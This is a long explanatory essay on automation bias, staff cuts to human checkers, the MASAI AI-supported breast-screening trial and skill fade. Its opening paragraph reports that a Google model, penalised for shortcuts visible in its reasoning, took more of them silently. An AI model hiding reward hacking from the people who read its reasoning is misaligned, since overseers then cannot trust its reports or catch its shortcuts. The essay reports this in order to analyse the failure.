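Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed this rise. To measure it, Google must have had another way to detect shortcuts.

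The correction is the same as for the invented inspection records in the Boeing case: divide what the check found by the check's recall. If the two percentages cover all the shortcuts the model took, reading the reasoning had a recall of 88.8% before the penalty and 63.6% after it. For every 100 shortcuts that the model discussed openly before, the totals would be

100 / 0.888 ≈ 113

39 / 0.636 ≈ 61

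On these assumptions, the model took about 46% fewer shortcuts instead of 61% fewer, and the number it took silently rose from about 13 to 22. Some of the improvement would be real, but the remaining shortcuts would be harder to find. The calculation also assumes that the 61% fall and the two shares come from the same tasks.

Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A second team of inspectors could have explained Boeing's falling defect count. But the reasoning of Google's model had become less likely to show its shortcuts, so a second reader of that reasoning would have been misled as well. Only a check on what the model did could show whether it was taking fewer shortcuts or just revealing fewer of them.

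## Why managers cut testing staff

When Meta cut its risk reviewers, the executive in charge cited the performance of an automated system but gave no figures. Many companies now cut staff before the AI meant to replace them has a track record. The evidence for this comes from surveys about staff in general, so it shows how companies make these decisions but not how many testers they have let go.

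### Cutting before the evidence arrives

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) argued in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* that companies are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do soon. The two had surveyed 1,006 top executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to the trade publication HRTech Cube. The executives reported whether their organisations had cut jobs or slowed hiring, and whether this was in anticipation of AI or because of AI already in use.

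The full report found that, in anticipation of AI, 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring and 60% had reduced headcount, according to HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Only 2%, about 20 executives, reported large cuts due to actual use of AI. The report concludes that cuts in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" those from its actual use.

That ratio is too high because the two figures count different things. The 60% covers "actual or planned" reductions of any size, whereas Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* describes the 2% as large cuts. Including small cuts that followed from actual use would raise the 2% and lower the ratio. The survey's organisers also have a commercial interest, because the report recommends training executives and the Return on AI Institute, which Davenport and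 Srinivasan founded, sells that training as well as advice on AI strategy. Still, the gap is so wide that the main finding probably holds despite both objections.

Executives who cut staff in anticipation of AI were acting on a forecast about tools that had not yet produced much output. This is not quite automation bias, which means giving too much weight to a tool's output. A company that expects to need fewer people next year may sensibly stop hiring now if its forecasts are good, but so far such forecasts have been poor. In *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, McKinsey reports that 32% of the executives and other respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. 39% expect a reduction in the following year. If they overestimate by the same proportion, the true figure will be about 17%.

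Surveys disagree widely about how many companies have cut staff. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies that had revenues of at least a billion dollars and were already using AI agents and similar tools. Zepeda (2026) reports in *'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* that 80% of these companies had cut headcount.

| Survey | Companies covered | Share that cut staff |
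|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | 32 industries, 11 countries | 60%, in anticipation of AI (includes planned cuts) |
| Gartner | Very large companies already using AI agents and similar tools | 80%, for any reason |
| McKinsey | Respondents to a global survey | 14%, because of AI, in the past year |

Differences in the companies and the questions may explain much of the disagreement. None of the three figures measures how many jobs were cut, because a company that cuts one post in a thousand counts as much as one that cuts a fifth of its staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of executives, found little evidence that AI was reducing total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected to shrink because of AI, while smaller ones expected to grow a little.

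### How well people judge what AI does for them

Managers might also misjudge the AI they already have. In an experiment that Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) described in the *Harvard Business Review*, nearly 300 managers and executives looked at Nvidia's recent share prices and predicted what the price would be in a month. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed the shares with one another. Everyone then made a second prediction.

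The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their predictions got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their predictions improved. In the article's summary, Parra-Moyano and his co-authors suggest that the chatbot's authoritative tone and detailed answers gave its users a strong sense of assurance.

The result on confidence is more convincing than the result on accuracy, because all the predictions were about Nvidia's share price. If it had risen faster, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters. The experiment compared using a chatbot with talking to colleagues, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of talking to people who disagree. A manager who asks a chatbot whether AI can replace the testers, instead of asking the head of testing, could miss that benefit and become more confident without knowing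 more. But nobody in the experiment had to judge how well a tool performs or decide how many people to employ.

In early 2025, METR compared how much developers believed AI sped up their work with its measured effect. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own work, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

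Suppose a manager had planned staffing on the developers' own estimate. Work that took 100 hours without AI would seem to need 80 hours with it, so the manager might cut a fifth of the team. The work would really take 119 hours, and the smaller team would be short of a third of the time it needed:

(119 − 80) / 119 ≈ 0.33

Tools have improved a great deal since then, and the slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

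METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because the keenest AI users stayed away. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part left out some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but can't tell by how much.

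Developers may keep overestimating how much AI speeds them up even after it stops slowing them down. METR (2025) considered the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier gap between estimated and measured speedup. This suggests people can correct their estimates somewhat once they have seen measurements.

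METR studied developers rather than managers. Managers are further from the work and often have to rely on what developers report, so their estimates may be no better. METR also measured speed, whereas a decision to cut testers depends mainly on recall. Recall is probably harder to judge, since a developer can look at a clock but can't see the defects a tool has missed. This is an inference, because none of these studies asked anyone to estimate how many defects an automated check would find.

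### What has happened to tester jobs

The number of software testers in the United States fell in 2025, after changing little for several years. The figures below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Testers | Developers | Developers per tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 196,420 | 1,534,790 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 203,040 | – | – |
| 2024 | 201,700 | 1,693,800 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 187,600 | 1,717,800 | 9.2 |

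The first two rows come from a survey of employers, reported in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2023). The last two come from successive editions of the Bureau's career guide, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, which draws on a separate programme for projecting employment, so only these two are strictly comparable. Between those two editions, the number of testers fell by 14,100, or 7%, while the number of developers rose by 1.4%.

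Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall. In 2023 the employer survey had a standard error of 1.1% for testers, or about 2,200 people. If the 2024 and 2025 figures are about as precise, the standard error of the change between them is roughly 3,100, and the fall of 14,100 is more than four times that. Other errors could still matter, such as employers classifying jobs differently from one year to the next. The job site Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab (2025), warns that the Bureau's detailed occupation counts are less precise for year-to-year changes.

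The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its forecast for testers. In its 2025 edition, it projected that their number would grow by 10% over ten years, to 221,900 in 2034. A year later, it projected growth of 6%, to 198,200 in 2035. Even with that growth, the country would have fewer testers in 2035 than it had in 2024.

Data USA's *Software quality assurance analysts and testers* puts the number of testers at only 93,020 in 2024, up from 88,085 a year earlier. The Bureau's total for 2024 is more than twice as high, perhaps because many people whom employers count as testers call themselves engineers. The Data USA figures stop before 2025, so they can't be used to check the recent fall. But they suggest that changes in job titles could make testers seem to disappear even when someone still does their work.

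Data from job advertisements are available sooner but are less specific. Business Today reported Indeed's data in August 2025 under the headline *AI engineers in, QA testers out*. Economists at Indeed Hiring Lab were more cautious. They found that advertisements for technology jobs in July 2025 were 36% below early 2020, but that nearly half of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They saw no "smoking gun" linking the fall to AI, though they thought AI might be holding back a recovery.

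Two broader studies of US job advertisements reached different results. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) compared occupations by how much AI could affect them and found little sign of a separate decline in postings due to AI. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior ones, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. These findings can both be true if AI mainly changes which developers companies want, rather than how many.

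Demand for developers has since picked up. According to Fortune (2026), the number of software development jobs advertised on Indeed rose by 14% in the year to April 2026, and Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software's share of all advertisements was rising in most large, rich economies. These figures don't show whether demand for testers also rose. If it did not, each remaining tester has to check the work of more developers, and AI tools may also be increasing the amount of code each developer produces.

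The best official figures show a fall of 7% in one year in one country, but they can't show how much of it is due to AI. The Bureau's counts would look much the same whether employers replaced testers with automated checks, gave testing to developers, moved the work abroad or changed job titles.

### Microsoft's testers

Companies were cutting testers long before AI could review code. In July 2014 Microsoft announced up to 18,000 job cuts, most of them in the phone business it had just bought from Nokia. The remaining cuts included many of its dedicated software testers. Microsoft had traditionally employed many testers, many of whom wrote automated tests, to work alongside its developers. Satya Nadella, who had become chief executive that year, told Bloomberg that it often made sense for developers to test and fix their own code.

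His reason had more to do with organisation than with any particular tool. A developer who hands code to a separate team may wait days to hear about a problem, and may take less care because somebody else will look for bugs. Boeing's managers made a similar argument about mechanics. Automated tests did make the change easier, since developers could run them without a tester. Microsoft also launched a programme that autumn in which volunteers tried early versions of Windows and reported faults.

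In October 2018 Microsoft stopped distributing a Windows update because it deleted some users' files. Microsoft said about one in 10,000 people who had installed it reported losing data. Some volunteers had reported the same problem before the release, but few others had endorsed their reports, and Microsoft missed them. Microsoft then added a way for volunteers to say how serious a problem was.

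The volunteers had found the defect, but nobody had the job of working out which of thousands of reports mattered. A dedicated tester might have done so. However, Microsoft also released faulty updates when it had thousands of testers. Its decision to remove them is a precedent for other managers, but it is unclear whether this made Windows worse, because Microsoft has not published a count of escaped defects before and after 2014.

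### Two stories about replacing testers with AI

In a widely repeated story, a company replaced its testers with AI and lost $6 million as a result. The story probably comes from an anonymous Reddit post, and no named company, employee or document seems to support it. Rosie Sherry, who runs the Ministry of Testing, an online community for software testers, wrote in April 2026 that a popular Reddit post about AI replacing testers was "99% probably not true", and noted that the account behind it was about two months old. She did not mention a sum of money, so she may have meant a different post.

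A new account is weak evidence of a hoax, because a real employee who wanted to stay anonymous would also create one. Something like the story may well have happened. But without a name, nobody can check whether the company existed, whether it dismissed its testers, or whether they would have caught the fault.

QA.tech, which sells AI testing agents, reports that Pricer, a maker of electronic shelf labels for shops, went from eight testers to two after it began using the agents. QA.tech says Pricer now has fewer bugs in production and saves about 390 hours of testing every quarter.

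QA.tech has an interest in this account, but its figures are still informative. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so six testers would provide about 3,120. The 390 hours are three-quarters of one tester's time, or an eighth of what Pricer gave up. Unless the figure leaves out most of what the agents do, most of the reduction must have another explanation. Developers may have taken over some of the testing, or the team may have been larger than it needed to be. A manager who concluded from this account that AI can do the work of six testers would be going beyond the seller's own figures.

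### Over-hiring, and cost cutting that companies attribute to AI

Many companies had hired too many people after the pandemic. Advertisements for US technology jobs more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Even after a small fall in 2024, employment in computing and mathematical jobs was 19% higher than in 2019, while employment across the whole economy was 2.4% higher. An economist at Indeed told CIO Dive that this overstaffing partly explained the weak hiring of 2025. An overstaffed company might cut testers whatever it believed about AI.

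AI was the most common reason that US employers gave for job cuts in 2026, accounting for 116,175 announced cuts, according to HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. This count relies on employers' own explanations, and some may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting that they hired too many people, which critics call "AI washing". Fortune (2026) attributes some of the largest cuts, including Amazon's, to ordinary cost cutting. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in its index of about 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, a decline too widespread for AI alone to explain.

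Adopting AI doesn't necessarily lead companies to want fewer people. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said in 2026 that demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Fortune. In April 2026, more than 47% of Indeed's advertisements for software development jobs mentioned AI. Employers that mention AI in an advertisement may not use it much, but the pattern suggests that companies don't stop hiring as soon as AI can do part of the work.

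If companies often cite AI for cuts they make for other reasons, managers may trust it less than their announcements suggest, and over-hiring would explain some cuts better than automation bias would. The cuts would be no safer, because a company that dismisses testers to save money relies on its automated checks just as heavily as one that dismisses them because it trusts the checks. The company saving money may also be less likely to measure the checks' recall, since it didn't base its decision on their accuracy.

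The cuts have not clearly paid off. In Gartner's survey of 350 executives, the companies that cut the most staff had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut the least. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) reports that layoffs that companies attribute to AI damage employees' opinion of AI, which is one of the strongest predictors of how productive a firm becomes with it. The researcher's team analysed millions of job reviews and hundreds of announcements of layoffs and AI investments. Neither finding proves that cuts are harmful, because companies already in trouble may cut more and have unhappier staff.

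### Will companies hire people back?

On 9 September 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029, companies would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off to replace with AI, often at a much higher cost. The prediction received more attention in November, when Woollacott (2026) reported it in *Replacing workers with AI?* Gartner didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the 30% figure, and it sells advice on how to use AI without making such mistakes.

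In February, Gartner (2026) had predicted that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. The two forecasts are compatible, because the earlier one counts companies and the later one counts employees. Both will be hard to test because official statistics don't record why people lost their jobs, and a company that rehires a tester as a "quality engineer" may not call this a reversal.

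There is already some evidence of rehiring. In a survey by Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, nearly a third of employers said they had refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut because of AI, and 35.6% said they had refilled more than half. The analytics firm Visier found that companies had rehired only 5.3% of the employees they had let go, according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*. Careerminds asked about roles and Visier counted people, so hiring someone new for an old post would raise only the Careerminds figure.

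The same article documents one case of a company reversing job cuts. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an automated voice system and announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant. It then withdrew the cuts and said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Companies rarely admit so clearly that managers misjudged how much work would remain.

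When a voice system fails in customer service, customers complain within minutes and queues grow, so managers soon find out. If a company has too few testers, however, the extra defects may take months to reach users, who may never connect them with the missing testers. Companies could therefore rehire fewer testers than call-centre staff even if cutting the testers was the bigger mistake, so a low rate of rehiring would not show that the cuts had been safe.

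### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

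Awareness may be the weakest of these protections. In Skitka's study, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as the others. The Act's strictest rule, which doesn't depend on awareness, applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act doesn't specify how many people must do the checking for other high-risk systems.

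These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Most software testing will fall outside the rules even then. An AI tool that reviews an online shop's code is not on the list of high-risk uses and is not a safety component of a regulated product, so a company can dismiss everyone who used to check that code without breaching either article. The Act does require companies to test high-risk AI systems before selling them, but it doesn't say that people must do the testing. The list includes AI for decisions about ending employment, so a company that used AI to decide which of its testers to dismiss could come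 under the rules, but one that replaced all of them with AI would not.

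## Breast screening with AI in place of a second reader

In a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI system replaced the second radiologist for most breast scans, and researchers then counted the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Boeing, Amazon and Meta have published no such count for their own cuts in human checking.

### Two readers for every scan

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray), which is called double reading. The radiologists can discuss a doubtful case at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests. Where the second reader works independently of the first, as in Germany, double reading is the kind of separate check that the flight simulator experiments did not test.

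Double reading takes a lot of work to find a few cancers, about five for every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial. It also misses many. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so health services have good reason to want to automate the second reading.

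### How the trial divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

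In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only after examining the scan themselves.

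This is a form of cognitive forcing, which usually uses up the time a tool is supposed to save. MASAI avoided that problem because it saved the second radiologist's time rather than the first's. The protection was incomplete, though, because a radiologist who saw a score of 2 already knew the AI rated the scan as low risk.

Sixteen radiologists took part, fourteen of whom had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The same radiologists therefore worked both with and without the AI, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results.

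| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved may have been less than 44%, because the trial counted readings rather than minutes, and looking at a scan again with the AI's marks takes time.

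Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early is probably useful. The AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which may never cause harm. But radiologists with AI found only 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see, compared with 40 under double reading. That difference could easily be chance, but it is worth monitoring.

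### Interval cancers as escaped defects

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Like an escaped defect in software, it has got past every check. Interval cancers are much easier to count than most escaped defects, because software users may never report a bug, while Sweden records cancers in a registry that researchers can match with screening results.

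*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The counts of 82 and 93 in the table follow from these rates.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which asks whether a new method is at least not much worse than the old one. Researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, and this limit is the non-inferiority margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the AI method would pass only if the trial could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading:

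1.2 × 1.76 ≈ 2.11 per 1,000

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate under double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI method passed. The true effect could still be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. An expert panel made the same point in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, though it supported reading with AI.

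Many interval cancers, unlike most escaped defects, were not detectable at the time of the check. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 of them (31%).

This means the 20% margin could allow a much larger percentage rise in missed cancers. If the Swiss share applies to Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers under double reading were visible but missed by the readers. A 20% rise in the total would add about 19 cancers. If all of these were also visible, the number missed would rise from 29 to 48, or by 64%. By the same reasoning, the trial's result can't rule out a rise of about 58%. The best estimate is still a small fall, but a "non-inferior" result does not exclude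 a serious rise in missed cancers.

Gommers and her co-authors also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Doctors call this share sensitivity, and it is the same measure as a check's recall:

338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 0.805

262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 0.738

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have become apparent within two years. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Earlier detection may still help these women, but recall can rise in this way without a similar fall in escaped defects.

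### Radiologists who follow wrong suggestions

Experiments on individual radiologists are much less reassuring. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the share fell from about 82% to about 46%.

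Every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong by themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees, has a similar weakness. It counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although a trainee might have made the same mistake alone.

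*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Among scans with false AI findings, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's findings. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. There seem to have been only three readers at each level, so the result for experts is weak evidence that experience protects people, and Dratsch's experts clearly showed the bias. The brain-scan result also concerns false alarms, whereas the main danger in removing a second reader is that nobody notices a cancer the AI missed.

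### How MASAI could succeed despite automation bias

The experiments measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, whereas MASAI measured the overall result across tens of thousands of scans. On most of those scans, accepting an all-clear from the AI would have done no harm.

The AI gave 48,875 scans a score from 1 to 9. Even if all 420 cancers in the AI group, including interval cancers, had been on those scans, the reassurance would have been wrong less than 1% of the time. The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong 30% of the time. Experiments also tend to include far more cancer than real screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

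False alarms were common in MASAI, since at least 3,380 of the 3,800 scans that scored 10 belonged to women without cancer. But the radiologists were good at rejecting them. They were told to call back women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false. They called back only 39% of these women, so they were not simply accepting the AI's results.

The scores were also meant to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", which would make readers more alert to cancer on high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The idea relies on the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87% of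 the cancers found by screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, about one in 13 of the scans scoring 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest.

Radiologists therefore saw cancers often on the scans that contained most of them, and two of them read each of those scans. They probably became worse at finding the few cancers on the other scans, because cancers there were so rare and the AI's score was reassuring. If so, automation bias occurred in MASAI, but gains elsewhere outweighed it. The trial's totals can't show how large either effect was.

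One radiologist still read every scan, so a cancer that the AI scored low would be missed only if the radiologist missed it too. Replacing radiologists completely would have removed that protection, which would matter because the AI tends to miss the same cancers as people do. In the Norwegian study, the AI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, although many interval cancers may not have been visible to anyone.

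Trust also seems to have done less harm than the experiments would suggest. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support found about 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,033 women. The trial ended with 29% more, so the gain among the remaining women must have been about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing that it had been right. The jump could also be due to chance, since it is based on only about 150 cancers. But if trust did grow for that reason, this was closer to calibrated reliance than to automation bias, because the radiologists learned from biopsies and other tests whether the women they had called back had cancer. They had much less chance to learn about the cancers they had missed.

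Counting the interval cancers would have exposed a large failure, but it didn't make the radiologists better at finding those cancers. The radiologists may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a trial, as Boeing's mechanics probably were when auditors watched them.

### What a second reader would have added

MASAI compared one radiologist with AI against two radiologists without it. It did not include a group in which two radiologists read every scan with AI, so it can't show what the health service gave up by dropping the second reader. *AI software as a third reader* describes an earlier Swedish study in which two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone.

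A rough calculation suggests that the loss in MASAI was small. If the Swiss share applies, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were visible on the original scans. Even if all 25 were on scans that only one person read, and a second reader would have caught every one, that reader would have had to examine 48,875 more scans, or nearly 2,000 for each cancer. Standard double reading found one cancer for about every 420 readings. The second reader would also have found some cancers that otherwise waited until the next screening, so the actual number of scans per cancer would be lower. Even so, a radiologist could probably do more good elsewhere, if the health service used the time that way.

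Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final results, makes a similar argument. AJMC, a managed care journal, quotes her as saying that the findings might justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical work. She did not think the findings supported replacing staff, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

### Routine use and trials with fewer readers

Other large studies have also found more cancers with AI, but they are weaker evidence for removing a reader. The German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that PRAIM included 463,094 women and that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without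 it. Radiologists called back about the same share of women in both groups.

PRAIM kept two radiologists for every scan, so it shows what AI can add to double reading rather than whether AI can replace one of the readers. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and may have used it on different kinds of cases from those they read without it. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but a randomised trial would have controlled for them better.

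In Denmark, AI reduced the reading workload by 33.5%. The same review reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and that false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results from ordinary clinics are encouraging, but the women were not randomly assigned, so other changes in the screening programme or the population may explain part of the improvement.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that went further than MASAI by letting the AI classify low-risk scans as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading at the same time, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could compare which cancers each method found on the same scans.

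The AI method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But 14.8% more women were called back, and on that measure the method failed the non-inferiority test. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a three-dimensional image, both rates stayed about the same.

The Spanish result is more direct evidence than MASAI for letting AI clear some scans alone. It is not conclusive, because its main results did not include interval cancers. No national screening programme seems to have adopted this arrangement.

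England is testing a less drastic change. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a three-year trial that should include nearly 700,000 women and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). If the trial succeeds, some scans may need only one radiologist. The health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present method, whereas Boeing removed its inspections first.

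The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed EDITH but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A health service that stopped training radiologists now because it expected the trial to succeed would repeat the mistake of companies that cut staff because of AI's potential.

### Four sites, one product and sixteen radiologists

MASAI tested one AI product with one maker's X-ray machines in one part of one country. Its radiologists called back about 2% of women, whereas PRAIM's called back nearly 4%. The same AI might have a different effect on radiologists who call back more women. MASAI also didn't record the women's ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI worked equally well for different ethnic groups.

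Nearly all the radiologists were experienced, and the experiments suggest that beginners are more easily misled. This matters more with only one reader, because a beginner who accepts a false negative from the AI has no colleague to correct the mistake. A hospital could let only experienced radiologists read alone, but it would then need another way for beginners to gain experience.

Interval cancers also take years to count, and the software changes in the meantime. By the time the trial's final results appeared in January 2026, the Norwegian study had tested a newer version of Transpara. That version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it gave that score to no more of the interval cancers than the older version did. A hospital that updates its AI can't assume the trial's result still holds exactly, though a new version would have to be considerably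 worse to undo the benefit.

Hospitals also need readers in reserve. In MASAI, the AI failed to score 368 scans, mostly because of software faults, and those scans went back to standard double reading. That was easy in a trial where half the scans still had two readers. A hospital that had dismissed its second readers would have trouble doing the same if the software failed for a week.

Because a die roll before each session decided whether the radiologists used AI, they read without it in about half their sessions and kept practising that skill throughout the trial. In routine use they might never read without AI, and a study of endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, suggests that such skills can fade. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, and nobody tested whether its radiologists could still read as well without AI at the end.

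## Skill and training when AI does the checking

Long before AI could read breast scans, psychologists worried that people would lose skills by relying on machines. The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

### Less practice for a harder job

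Skills fade when people don't use them, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of watching a computer do the work. But operators take over only when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge doubted that classroom lessons could replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

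People who check work after an automated tool may have the same problem. The tool removes many of the easy faults, so the people checking have harder work and less practice. In the first invented example, careful people found 700 defects without the tool and 350 with it.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. This can make a staff cut look safer than it is. A company that keeps its best testers and stops training new ones may see no rise in escaped defects until those testers leave.

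Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers are unlikely to budget for this, since they see little reason to train people for something that hardly ever happens.

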